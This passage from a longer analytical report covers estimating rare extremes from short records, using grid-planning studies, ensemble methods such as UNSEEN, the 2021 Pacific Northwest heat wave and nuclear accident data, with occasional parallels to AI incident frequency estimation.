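These figures probably make the modelling choices look somewhat more important for reliability than they are. Correcting the wind data led the model to replace solar panels with onshore wind turbines, which generate about twice as much electricity per unit of capacity. Such a swap lowers total capacity even if the grid is no more reliable. The amount of backup capacity, which matters most in a drought, depended more on the weather year than on any modelling choice. The comparison also covers only five years, all of them hard, so it gives little information about the spread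 across the whole record. Still, a planner who adds decades of weather data but uses a poor wind correction will repeat the same error in every decade.

### The cost of covering every recorded year

If a reliable plan requires decades of weather data, accepting some outages may be cheaper. Ruggles and colleagues found that each further reduction in lost load became more expensive as they added planning years. They concluded that fewer years may be enough once planners compare the cost of protection with the cost of the outages it prevents.

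Other studies put the cost of protecting against shortages quite low. In *Robust Capacity Expansion Modelling for Renewable Energy Systems under Weather Uncertainty* (2025), Kebrich, Engelhardt and colleagues planned a German grid for each of 40 weather years, and each plan left shortages in several other years. They then added the periods that caused shortages to the planning data and optimised again until no shortages remained. With this and similar methods, the cheapest plans that covered all 40 years cost 1.6% to 2.9% more than the most expensive single-year plan. They cost 10% to 12% more than a plan for 2018, which the International Renewable Energy Agency recommends as a representative year.

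One weakness of the German study is that it paired all 40 years of wind and sun with the same year of electricity demand, which included a rare cold spell. Its most critical period combines that cold spell with the still, dark weather of early February 1994. The two may never have coincided, so some of the plan's cost may come from preparing for an event that is not in the record.

For Europe, Gøtske and colleagues calculated that adding 42 GW of reserve gas plants to the 1968 design would prevent shortages in all 62 years. The plants would run for about 20 hours a year and add 0.1% to the total cost, or roughly €780 million a year.

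Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of the electricity that customers would otherwise lose. The plants' fuel bill of €3 million implies that they burn about 150 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of gas a year at the assumed price. If they convert 40% of it into electricity, they prevent about 60 GWh of shortages and each kilowatt-hour costs around €13. Gøtske and colleagues value lost load at €100 per kilowatt-hour, similar to one estimate for the Texas blackout. At that value, the reserve is worth several times its cost. At the $10 per kilowatt-hour that Ruggles and colleagues charged for lost load in their tests, it would not quite pay for itself.

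A fixed value per kilowatt-hour also treats a four-day blackout as no worse than many brief cuts that add up to the same lost energy. The deaths in Texas make that hard to defend and suggest using a higher value for the rare, long blackouts that reserves are meant to prevent.

Backup plants may benefit society without being profitable for their owners. Grochowicz and colleagues (2026) let existing gas plants serve as backup and found that the plants did not recover their capital costs in any of the 80 weather years. They suggest paying owners to keep capacity available, whether or not an extreme week occurs.

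Covering every recorded year would not guarantee safety either. Under the simple formula, a plan that only just covers the hardest of 62 years has about a one in three chance of facing a harder year during 30 years of service.

### Stress tests

A stress test checks whether a system can get through a specified event, without estimating how likely the event is. Grochowicz and colleagues (2026) argue that planners do not need to model all 80 years if they include a few well-chosen hard ones. They recommend 1962/63 to test long-term supply and 1965/66 to test backup power in a short crisis. They report that Europe's grid operators chose the three weather scenarios in their latest adequacy assessment to represent the range of power plants' revenues, without considering how hard the weather was.

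This approach suits a short record because planners can define a test from one severe event but need many to estimate a probability. It also works better in a changing climate. *Leveraging Climate Services to Build Climate Resilient Power Systems* (2026) warns that past weather becomes less valid as a basis for long-term studies as the climate moves away from historical norms. Grochowicz and colleagues (2026) expect warming to make the cold, still winters of the early 1960s much less likely. A planner who treats 80 years of weather as equally likely samples would give those winters too much weight, but they can still serve as tests as long as they remain possible.

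A stress test does not give a failure rate, so planners cannot use it to decide how much protection is worth buying. The right test also depends on the grid. In the US simulations, heat made the worst wind droughts more damaging, so a test based on a European January would suit a US grid poorly. Someone also has to find the hard years first, which took Grochowicz and colleagues (2026) 80 separate optimisations.

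None of their 80 years combined a very harsh winter with an equally severe short crisis. A grid that passes the tests for 1962/63 and 1965/66 separately could still fail if a week like the one in January 1966 came during a winter like 1962/63.

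## Simulating weather that has not yet been recorded

If a harsh winter and a severe short crisis never coincided in 80 years of weather, the record cannot show how likely they are to coincide in future. Climate and forecast models can simulate thousands more winters in which to look for the combination. They calculate the movement of air, heat and moisture from physical equations, so they can produce storms and cold spells that no one has recorded.

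Meteorologists simulate many winters with one model by running it repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions. Each run is a member of an ensemble. The small differences grow, and after a few weeks the members have different weather. Weather services run ensembles every day to judge how uncertain their forecasts are. *Using expired weather forecasts to supply 10 000y of data* proposes reusing these forecasts, after their dates have passed, to plan a renewable European energy system.

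### How the UNSEEN method works

In January 2014, south-east England had 30% more rain than in any January for over a century, and cleaning up after the floods in the Thames valley cost more than £1 billion. *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues, 2017) used a large ensemble of simulations to find out whether anyone could have anticipated this. Its method is called UNSEEN, for "UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles". *An open workflow to gain insights about low-likelihood high-impact weather events* (Kelder, Marjoribanks and colleagues, 2022) later set out a full procedure, including two tests developed after the original study.

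The analyst first pools the ensemble members, treating each as an equally plausible version of the same season. Thompson and colleagues used the Met Office's retrospective forecasts, which started from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean every May and November from 1980. With 40 members for each start date, they had 22,400 simulated months from October to March, compared with 210 observed months.

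Pooling helps only if the members are independent. Kelder and colleagues discard the first month of every forecast, when the members still resemble each other, and measure the correlation between members in the rest. (About 6% of Thompson and colleagues' months were first months.) If N members have an average correlation of r, they are worth this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

For spring temperatures in Siberia, members of the forecasts made closest to the season had a correlation of about 0.2, so 25 members are equivalent to only about four independent ones. Adding members would hardly help, because the formula's result never exceeds 1/r, which is five here. The correlation may affect counts of rare extremes less, because the formula describes the precision of an average.

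Analysts next test for stability. A model starts from the observed climate but can drift towards one of its own, so they compare forecasts started at different times before the target month. In Kelder and colleagues' simulations of August temperatures in California, the forecasts started earliest were colder than the others.

The final test, fidelity, compares the simulations with observations. Thompson and colleagues drew thousands of series from the ensemble, each as long as the observed record, and calculated the mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of each. A region passed if each observed statistic fell within the range that covered 95% of its simulated values. Four of six regions in England and Wales passed. The two that failed include the mountains of Wales, probably because a model with grid cells 60 km wide cannot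 fully represent the extra rain that falls on hills.

If a test fails, analysts can drop the affected forecasts or adjust the simulations, for example by adding a constant to every temperature. Once the ensemble passes, they count the simulated events that exceed the record.

### Record rainfall in England

For south-east England, the count gave a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would break the rainfall record for that calendar month. Over ten winters, the chance is about 52%. Across the four regions that passed, the chance that at least one would break a record was 34% each winter. A month as wet as January 2014, when 205 mm of rain fell, had a chance of just over 1% a year.

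The large sample greatly narrowed the range of estimates. When Thompson and colleagues used only 35 simulated years, the length of the observed record, a month with 234 mm of rain had a 1% chance each year at the upper end of the range. Only two months in the full ensemble were that wet, a chance of 0.05% a year.

If the climate is stable and months are independent, the chance that next winter breaks at least one of six 35-year records is 1 − (35/36)⁶, or about 16%. The simulated chance is less than half of that, so either the recorded wet months were unusually wet or the model is too dry. Observations from 1880 to 2015 favour the first explanation, because the simulated risk of breaking a record from that longer period was still 6%, so including another century hardly raised the records.

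The UK government used the method in its National Flood Resilience Review, according to the Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall*.

The weakest step is the fidelity test, because it relies on the same short record that made simulation necessary. Suppose some level of rainfall occurs once in 50 years in reality but once in 100 years in the model. The chance that a 35-year record contains no such event is 49% in the first case and 70% in the second, so an empty record would barely distinguish the two. A model could pass the test and still be wrong about the frequency of extreme rainfall by a factor of two. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single model may make their results overconfident. Their observations also included January 2014 itself, so they did not show that the model would have passed the test before that month.

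A count of zero is especially hard to interpret. In 2020, spring in Siberia was hotter than in any of Kelder and colleagues' 75 simulations of that season. Either the heat was very rare or the model could not produce it. Tests showed that the simulations were too cold on average and that their variability was at the low end of the acceptable range. Kelder and colleagues eventually concluded that one simulation had predicted the heat wave, even though none was as hot as the real spring in the raw output.

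### Energy shortages in simulated weather

Van der Wiel, Stoop and colleagues (2019), in *Meteorological conditions leading to extreme low variable renewable energy production*, simulated 2,000 years of present-day weather with each of two climate models. They calculated daily electricity demand and wind and solar output for 15 European countries, assuming a future grid with far more renewable capacity. They measured shortfall as net load and selected the 200 worst days in 2,000 years as 1-in-10-year events.

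Neither the low output nor the high demand on these days was remarkable on its own. In the main model, the average output on such days was low enough to occur once every 2.2 years, and the average demand was high enough to occur about four times a year. A planner who looked only for low output would have picked mostly different days, since 42 of the 200 days with the lowest output were also among the 200 with the worst shortfalls. For two-week events, the overlap fell to six. Long spells of low output were most common in September, but long shortfalls came in midwinter.

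The worst days occurred under a large area of high pressure. The wind drops as soon as the high pressure settles over Europe, but the continent cools over several days as cold air drifts in from the north-east and heat escapes through clear night skies.

Van der Wiel and colleagues' 39 years of historical data contained only about four 1-in-10-year events, too few to check how often such events happen but enough to check what they look like. The historical events all fell within the range of the simulated ones, and the second climate model produced similar weather patterns. The simulated amounts of energy were less reliable. Average wind output was 2.1 TWh a day in one model and 1.3 in the other, compared with 2.6 in the historical data. The simulations are therefore better evidence of which weather causes shortfalls than of how large the shortfalls will be.

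Hutchins, Brayshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Unprecedented daily winter extremes for the UK energy sector*, applied UNSEEN to the UK's electricity demand minus its wind output. In more than 6,600 simulated winters, they found about a 1% chance each year of a day worse than any since 1961. The chance was ten times higher in the 1960s, when severe cold was more common. All the worst days had very little wind, and temperature determined how bad they were.

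Hutchins and colleagues tested the fidelity of the tail more directly. They fitted one GEV distribution to the coldest day of each winter and another to the calmest, and checked that the observed location, scale and shape parameters fell within the simulated range. But 66 observed winters leave the shape parameter very uncertain, so this test would catch only a large error. For demand minus wind output, they compared the whole distribution, not just its extremes.

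The 1% figure also applies only to single days, so it does not cover the week-long crises that determine how much storage and backup a grid needs. Hutchins and colleagues held the power system fixed and assumed that demand responds to cold as it did in 2017, so a switch to electric heating would raise the risk.

### Why European planners are adopting climate projections

These simulations describe roughly the present climate, but a high-voltage power line can last 80 to 100 years. European adequacy studies, which check whether a future grid can meet demand, have traditionally used historical weather. According to *Leveraging Climate Services to Build Climate Resilient Power Systems*, the European Commission and the EU's agency for energy regulators asked grid operators to account for climate change.

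Earlier versions of the operators' shared weather database contained only historical data, sometimes with temperatures adjusted for warming. Version 4.2 adds projections to 2100 from six climate models, each run under four emissions scenarios. Operators in France and Belgium had already used projections, but each used only one climate model, so their projections didn't show how much models disagree. The European operators planned to use the new database in their 2026 adequacy assessment and ten-year network plan.

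Even with more data, planners may miss the hardest years. Their power system models cannot process every simulated year, so they have to select some, and a selection meant to be representative can easily leave out a rare disaster.

Climate models can also get the frequency of the most important events wrong. In *Renewable energy lulls*, Poovadiyil compared two other sets of European energy data from climate models with historical data. The models typically produced too few winter spells of low wind and sun in northern Europe and too many in the south, by up to a few tens of percent in places. A northern planner who relied on these models would probably buy too little backup power.

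Correcting such errors can introduce new ones. Version 4.2 of the operators' database corrects each weather variable separately and relies on the underlying climate models to keep the variables consistent with each other. Van der Wiel and colleagues did not correct the errors in their simulations, because they wanted each day's wind, sun and temperature to stay physically consistent.

### Weather generators and resampling

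A stochastic weather generator produces long series with much less computation. It is a statistical model fitted to past weather, with quantities such as the chance that a wet day follows a dry one, and it can generate random sequences of any length. Resampling is an even simpler method, in which the analyst puts recorded days or weeks in a new order.

Both methods can produce combinations that are missing from the record. But a generator preserves only the links its designers built in, and Thompson and colleagues warn that statistical models can give physically unrealistic results. If analysts resample whole days, no new day can be worse than the worst recorded one.

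Shuffling single days also destroys long spells. Suppose one winter day in 20 is windless, and a windless day has a 60% chance of being followed by another. The chance that a windless week begins on a given day is 0.05 × 0.6⁶, or about 1 in 430. If the days are shuffled, it falls to 0.05⁷, or about 1 in 1.3 billion. The shuffled series has the right number of windless days but almost no windless weeks. It also loses the gradual cooling that makes high pressure over Europe so damaging.

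Simulating wind and temperature separately loses the correlation between them, and annual data may not reveal the error. Van der Wiel and colleagues found no overall relationship between renewable output and demand, probably because two effects cancel out. Winter is both windier and colder than summer, but in winter high pressure can bring calm and cold together. A weather generator built on the overall correlation would treat output and demand as independent and underestimate the risk of a winter shortage.

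Broken links can also exaggerate risk. This may have happened in the German planning study that combined 40 years of wind and sun with one year's cold spell. Analysts can preserve more of the links by resampling whole weeks, keeping every variable and location together, but this gives them fewer new combinations.

### Training an AI weather model without strong cyclones

AI weather models learn from past data to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours. They run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical models, so they could generate very large ensembles. But to estimate tail risks, they must produce storms stronger than any they were trained on. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such model, FourCastNet, could do this.

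The researchers made five training sets from weather data for 1979 to 2015 and trained FourCastNet five times on each. From one set, they removed strong cyclones by deleting every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm. This removed 25% of the data. From another set, used as a control, they deleted the same amount at random but kept all the strong cyclones. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

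| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| 25% removed at random, strong cyclones kept | About as good as with complete data |
| No strong cyclones anywhere | Far too weak |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | In that ocean, much better than with none anywhere |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | In that ocean, much better than with none anywhere |

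A version of FourCastNet trained without any strong cyclones forecast that growing storms would stop strengthening at around 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than anything in the training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Yet it did as well as the version trained on the full data on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of storms, so routine tests would not have revealed the problem.

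The reduced training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These did not help FourCastNet, because temperature contrasts in the atmosphere drive such storms, whereas heat released by condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped, so the training examples had to involve the same physical process at a similar strength but could come from a different place.

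The experiment covered only one model and one kind of extreme. Newer models forecast cyclones better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones, and the two in operational use improved on a leading physical forecast by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe. These models were not retrained without strong cyclones, so their performance does not contradict Sun and colleagues' result. If that result also holds for AI models that simulate long periods of climate, we may learn little more about the strongest storms from a million years of simulated weather than from the few decades of data used to train the models.

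Researchers can also use a simulator to search for one plausible disaster without estimating its probability. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Planners could use such a storm as a stress test, but they would still need evidence that the model is realistic for storms that strong.

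A simulator, including one for AI incidents, can produce an unseen event only if it contains the mechanism that causes it. Physical models represent the mechanisms behind large areas of high pressure better than those behind rain on hills or droughts that intensify as the soil dries out. Even a perfect weather model could have simulated thousands of Texas cold spells before 2021 without revealing the fuel shortage, because it would not have included the gas wells.

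## The 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave and statistics that change over time

Simulated weather is one way to make up for a short record. Another is to keep the observed record and account for climate change in the statistical model. The June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada exposed a weakness in the usual way of doing this.

The heat wave broke local records by several degrees. On 29 June, the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, the highest temperature ever measured in Canada, and wildfires reached the village the next day. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of 619 heat-related deaths in British Columbia, 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon. The standard model, when fitted to the years before 2021, gave such heat a probability of zero.

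### A distribution that moves with the climate

The standard model is a nonstationary GEV distribution. It has the same formula as the ordinary GEV, but its location parameter moves with a covariate, usually the global mean temperature:

μ(t) = μ₀ + α × T(t)

T(t) is the global mean temperature in year t, and α is how far the region's annual maxima shift for each degree of global warming. The scale σ and the shape ξ stay constant. The analyst therefore estimates four numbers (μ₀, α, σ and ξ) instead of three.

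In this model, the return period of a given temperature depends on the year. Analysts usually report the return period "in today's climate", which they calculate with T at its current value. If the climate keeps warming, the average wait will be shorter than the reported return period.

The difference can be large. With σ = 1.7 °C and ξ = −0.2, which are close to the values for the Pacific Northwest, a 1-in-1,000-year temperature is 6.4 °C above μ. If μ rises by 1 °C, the return period of that temperature falls to about 150 years. If μ instead rises by 0.04 °C a year, which is twice a global warming rate of 0.2 °C per decade, the chance of reaching that temperature at least once in 50 years is about 36%, compared with 5% in an unchanging climate.

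### The limit that the heat wave passed

Philip and colleagues carried out an attribution study of the heat wave, estimating how much climate change had altered its likelihood and severity. They used a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. They averaged each day's maximum temperature over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took the highest average for each year since 1950. The highest value before 2021 was 34.0 °C, and the 2021 value was 39.7 °C.

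They first fitted the model to the data up to 2020. The fit looked very good, with the annual maxima rising about twice as fast as the global mean temperature. But ξ was about −0.4, and a negative ξ implies an upper limit:

upper limit = μ − σ/ξ

The limit for the 2021 climate was 35.5 °C, with a margin of error of 1.3 °C. The observed temperature was 4.2 °C above it.

The limit is very sensitive to ξ. With σ = 2 °C, changing ξ from −0.2 to −0.3 lowers the limit from μ + 10 °C to μ + 6.7 °C, but lowers the 10-year return level only from μ + 3.6 °C to μ + 3.3 °C. A 71-year record contains about seven events at that level, which is too few to detect a difference of a third of a degree and therefore too few to locate the limit. For the same reason, a good fit to past data gave little assurance that the estimated limit was right.

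Philip and colleagues then tried two other ways of using the 2021 event.

| Treatment of 2021 | Estimated ξ | Return period in the climate of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | about −0.4 | infinite |
| Temperature left out, but the limit must be above 39.7 °C | about −0.2 | at least 10,000 years |
| Included like any other year | about −0.2 | about 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

The second approach fitted the earlier years noticeably worse. Philip and colleagues found none of the three fully satisfactory, but chose the last for their estimate of 1,000 years. The 95% interval for ξ under that approach ran from −0.5 to 0. With σ at 1.7 °C, the upper limit would be μ + 3.4 °C if ξ were −0.5, and there would be no limit if ξ were 0.

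They combined this fit with climate models and concluded that warming had made the heat wave at least 150 times more likely and about 2 °C hotter. Their best estimate is that such heat would return every 5 to 10 years once global warming reaches 2 °C, 0.8 °C more than in 2021. But the lower end of their range is only a threefold increase in probability, or a return period of about 330 years.

### Why short records set the limit too low

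A single failure could be bad luck, so climate scientists checked whether the method also fails in simulations, where they can compare an estimate from a short record with one from thousands of years. In *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?* (2023), Zeder, Sippel and Fischer used two large ensembles of climate simulations and artificial data drawn from GEV distributions. In the main test, described in *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records* (2023), they fitted the nonstationary model to 71-year pieces of individual simulations and compared the results with a fit to the whole ensemble.

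As Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis had found for rainfall, short records tended to make ξ too low, especially with maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method. This made rare heat look rarer than it was. The bias disappears in large samples but gets worse while the climate is warming, probably in part because the current year is then at the extreme end of the covariate's range, where errors in the estimated trend matter most. Bayesian fitting, which starts from a prior distribution, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

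An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The challenges of assessing low-likelihood temperature extremes with empirical data* (2022), searched about 37,000 simulated years for cases in which the next year's hottest day exceeded the fitted limit. Such cases were common, mostly during the period of warming, and the estimate of ξ made before each one was consistently too low.

Like Coles, Zeder and colleagues warn against symmetric confidence intervals. In the example with σ = 2 °C, if the estimate ξ = −0.3 is off by up to 0.1 in either direction, the limit lies between μ + 5 and μ + 10, so it could be 3.3 °C higher than estimated but only 1.7 °C lower. Underestimating the limit is the more dangerous error, and a symmetric interval understates how large that error could be.

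A distribution fitted to a short record can give zero probability to a heat wave that is possible, even without a warming trend. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, took 50 simulations of the years 1850 to 2020 from one climate model and removed the average warming. They found 351 places with a temperature distribution similar to the Pacific Northwest's and at least one very extreme hot day. At each place, they fitted an ordinary GEV to 71 years without that day, usually the years just before it. The GEV passed a standard test of fit at 350 of the 351 places, but at 64% of them it gave the extreme day's temperature a probability of zero, although that temperature had occurred once in 8,550 simulated years.

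McKinnon and Simpson chose these cases because they contained an extreme event, so the 64% failure rate does not apply to ordinary years. Still, the result shows that an estimated probability of zero from 71 years of data is weak evidence that an event cannot happen.

### Whether to include the event that prompted the study

Including the heat wave in the fit raises its estimated probability above zero, but tends to make the estimate too high. Researchers carried out the study because the heat wave had happened, and a record that ends with a disaster for this reason contains more extreme heat, on average, than one that ends on an arbitrary date. Leaving the heat wave out tends to make the estimate too low, because nothing so extreme occurred in the remaining years.

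The research network behind the Philip study, World Weather Attribution, used to leave out the event being studied to be conservative. Its members later decided they could include the event if they had not defined it by how extreme it was. Philip and colleagues argue that their study partly meets this condition. They chose the general region because of the heat, but set its boundaries by population and terrain.

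Miralles and Davison (2023), in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, consider this rule inadequate, because the timing of a study can bias the result even if its boundaries are fair. They recommend building the reason for the study into the fit. Suppose that researchers start a study the first time the temperature passes some threshold η. Every earlier year must then have been below η, and the last year above it. With f as the probability density of the annual maximum and F(η) as the chance that it stays below η, the likelihood of the record is

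[product over earlier years of f(x) / F(η)] × f(x_last) / (1 − F(η))

The analyst chooses the parameters that maximize this. The divisions correct for the fact that the threshold determined when the record ended.

Miralles and Davison applied the method to Portland's airport, where the temperature reached 46.7 °C in 2021. They assumed that a study would begin when the annual maximum was at least 4 °C above its 1981–2010 average. The corrected return period was 1,830 years, with a 95% interval from 183 to 16,987. Including 2021 without the correction gave 736 years, and excluding it gave an infinite return period. Including 2021 also increased the estimated effect of warming. The estimated chance of exceeding Portland's previous record had risen 3.3-fold since 1951 with 2021 included and 1.4-fold with it excluded.

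The correction requires a threshold that nobody wrote down in advance, so Miralles and Davison suggest trying several plausible ones. The corrected estimates are also very uncertain. In their simulations with heavy-tailed data, the estimated return period for a true 1,000-year event could easily fall anywhere between 250 and 4,000 years. They advise against giving a return period for the triggering event if it can be avoided.

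Zeder and colleagues also found that including the event leaves the estimates biased. Neither including nor excluding it is safe by default, and reporting only one of the two results hides much of the uncertainty. Anyone who estimates the frequency of a type of AI failure just after a notorious incident must also decide whether to include that incident.

### How surprising the heat wave was

Researchers also select events by place. If equally severe heat in any of S independent regions would have prompted a study, a 1-in-m-year event will occur in at least one of them about once every m/S years. Philip and colleagues estimate that the heat wave covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so roughly 60 regions of that size would fit on land. A 1-in-1,000-year heat wave should therefore occur in one of them about every 15 years, and observing one does not necessarily mean that the model is wrong.

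McKinnon and Simpson got a much longer return period from their simulations. They compared each weather station with simulated places that had similar skewness and kurtosis. The model could produce heat as extreme as the 2021 heat wave at all but one station. But the most extreme readings, more than 4.5 standard deviations above normal, occurred only about once in 100,000 years. This estimate is for single locations from mid-June to mid-July, with the warming trend removed, so it is not directly comparable with the 1,000 years for the regional average.

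They still regard bad luck as the most likely explanation. They reason that if the world has about 30 independent regions and a weather system lasts a week, a century contains about 156,000 separate weather events, and some will be very extreme by chance. However, they estimated the heat wave's frequency per year, not per week. Thirty regions over 100 years provide 3,000 regional years, in which one would expect only 0.03 heat waves with a return period of 100,000 years. Each region contains many places that could set such a record, which raises the expected number, but the heat wave remains surprising on these numbers, and the model may underestimate how often such heat occurs.

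Philip and colleagues raise another possibility, that feedbacks such as dry soil amplified the heat and put it in a different statistical population from earlier heat waves. If so, no curve fitted to the earlier years could have predicted it, just as no one could have learned from 17 mild winters when Texas gas plants would freeze. The evidence for such feedbacks is limited. The preceding months had been dry but not extremely so, and about 1% of earlier June and July days had a closely similar pattern of air pressure.

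Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Anthropogenic contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* that the event was too far outside the record for statistical models to show the human influence on it. They instead simulated the same weather with and without human-caused warming. From this they estimated a human contribution of about 1 °C, but not how often such a heat wave should occur.

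### Choosing covariates and combining stations

A nonstationary model depends on its covariate. Philip and colleagues averaged the global temperature over four years to reduce the effect of El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that temporarily raises the global temperature. *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (2023) argues that natural variation in the global temperature and its uncertain link to regional extremes can still lead to inaccurate conclusions.

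In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) tested whether more covariates would have helped. They used records from 438 US weather stations for 1950 to 2020 and replaced global temperature with the warming effect of greenhouse gases. They then added drought, the state of the tropical Pacific and whether the area around each station had become urban. Finally, they linked the stations statistically. The table gives the share of stations where the 2021 heat exceeded the best estimate of the upper limit.

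| Model | Stations above the limit |
|---|---|
| Each station separately, greenhouse gases only | 38% |
| Each station separately, all covariates | 28% |
| All covariates, with parameters that vary smoothly across the region | 10.3% |
| The same, also allowing one heat wave to affect many stations | 3.4% |

The extra covariates raised the number of parameters per station from four to nine, but most of the improvement came from combining information across stations. Neighbouring stations have similar climates, so data from each can help estimate its neighbours' ξ. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) also uses a GEV model that links nearby places.

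Zhang and colleagues left 2021 out of the fit, but they designed the model after the heat wave to explain it. High limits also make the test easier to pass, and some of the new limits were very high because ξ was close to zero. A limit above the observed temperature does not show that the model assigns that temperature the right probability.

Covariates that help explain a past year may be less useful for planning. The limits in the table use the drought conditions of 2021, when much of Washington and Oregon was already very dry. A planner estimating the risk for 2035 does not know whether there will be a drought that year, and so must average over the possibilities.

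### The dispute over stationarity

Hydrologists had been arguing about nonstationary models for years before the heat wave. Water engineers had long assumed stationarity, meaning that rivers vary within fixed bounds that can be estimated from past flows. In a 2008 *Science* article titled *Stationarity Is Dead*, Milly and colleagues argued that human-caused climate change had made this assumption invalid, and that planners should stop treating it as the default and use models that allow for change.

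Serinaldi and Kilsby replied in 2015, in *Stationarity is undead*, that extra parameters fitted to short records can add more error than they remove. A nonstationary model also assumes that the fitted pattern of change will continue throughout the planning period, which they argued is justified only if analysts understand the mechanism behind the change. Otherwise, they preferred a stationary model with realistic margins of error, though they did not claim that the climate is constant.

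A simplified calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose that annual maxima vary around a straight-line trend with standard deviation s, and that a planner wants the average for the final year of an n-year record. Ignoring the trend gives the average for the middle of the record, which is too low by half the total rise. Fitting the trend removes this error, but makes the variance of the estimate about four times as large, increasing it from s²/n to 4s²/n. The two methods are equally accurate when

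(total rise / 2)² = 3s²/n

If s is 1.8 °C, roughly the value for the Pacific Northwest, fitting a trend to 71 years of data is worthwhile when the total rise is more than about 0.7 °C. With ten years of data, the threshold is about 2 °C. McKinnon and Simpson report that summer maximum temperatures in the region have risen by about 1.5 °C since 1960, and the physical cause is well understood. Milly and colleagues' position therefore holds for the location parameter here. AI incident records are closer in length to the ten-year case, but AI systems also change much faster than the climate.

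The case for letting σ or ξ change is weaker, because even a constant ξ is hard to estimate from 71 years of data. McKinnon and Simpson found that very hot days had warmed faster than typical days at 43 of 69 stations, but the differences were not statistically significant. But in their simulations of this century, the most extreme heat became more common even after they removed the average warming. A model in which only the location parameter changes would miss that increase, though the observed record is still too short to confirm the increase.

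## Nuclear accidents: a tail fitted to human-made failures

The nuclear industry redesigns equipment and retrains operators after a serious accident, so the earlier record becomes a less reliable guide to future accidents. AI developers also patch their systems after incidents. Nuclear power is therefore a closer parallel to AI than the weather is, since the climate does not change in response to a heat wave.

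The nuclear industry mostly estimates its risks by probabilistic safety assessment. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and work out the probability of each. Nobody can prove that the list is complete, and the record of actual disasters is too short to check the results. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five core damage accidents at commercial reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, which is the guideline for existing plants, the chance of five or more would be about 2%. But the same earthquake and tsunami struck all three Fukushima reactors. If the Fukushima accidents count as one, the total is three, and the chance of three or more at the same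 frequency is 19%.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) obtained a larger sample by including much smaller accidents, and then fitted a tail to the accidents' costs.

### Gathering and costing the events

The researchers counted any unintended event at a nuclear energy facility that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. They included mines, fuel plants and transport as well as reactors. They searched English-language newspapers, company filings, reports and academic papers for words such as "nuclear power" close to words such as "leak" or "meltdown", and found 174 events between 1946 and 2014. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's companion paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), extended the catalogue to 216 events.

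The cost of each event, in 2013 dollars, included destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims. Each death added $6 million, which is at the low end of the values US agencies use.

The official alternative was the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which rates events from 1 to 7. Only 72 of the 174 events had a rating, and coverage varied from 74% in Western Europe to 20% in North America. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below, but Wheatley and colleagues found that costs rose only about 2.7-fold per level. Fukushima would have needed a rating of 10.6 for its cost to fit that trend. INES is not designed to measure cost, but its ratings also matched poorly with the amount of radiation released.

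The scale treats near misses even less consistently. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, point out that an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 disaster should rate about 6, but the rules cap it at 3. People who rate the severity of AI incidents also have to decide whether to score the harm done or the harm narrowly avoided.

### Events per reactor-year

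Small events often go unreported, so Wheatley and colleagues used only those costing at least $20 million. They divided each year's count by the number of operating reactors and modelled the counts as a Poisson process whose rate could rise or fall exponentially over time.

A model with a break at Chernobyl fitted better than a single trend. Its rate dropped from about 0.010 events per reactor-year just before the accident to 0.004 just after, with no statistically significant decline since. The recommended rate for 2014 was 0.002 to 0.003, or roughly one event a year across 388 reactors. A simple average since 1970 would have been too high because it includes the more dangerous early years.

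The rate is measured per reactor-year but includes events at other facilities, such as spills at fuel plants, so it depends partly on how much other nuclear activity accompanies each reactor. Reporting also varies. From 1980 onwards, North America had 0.0074 events per reactor-year, three times the rate in Western Europe. Some of this gap may arise because the search was in English and US records are relatively open.

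### The heavy tail

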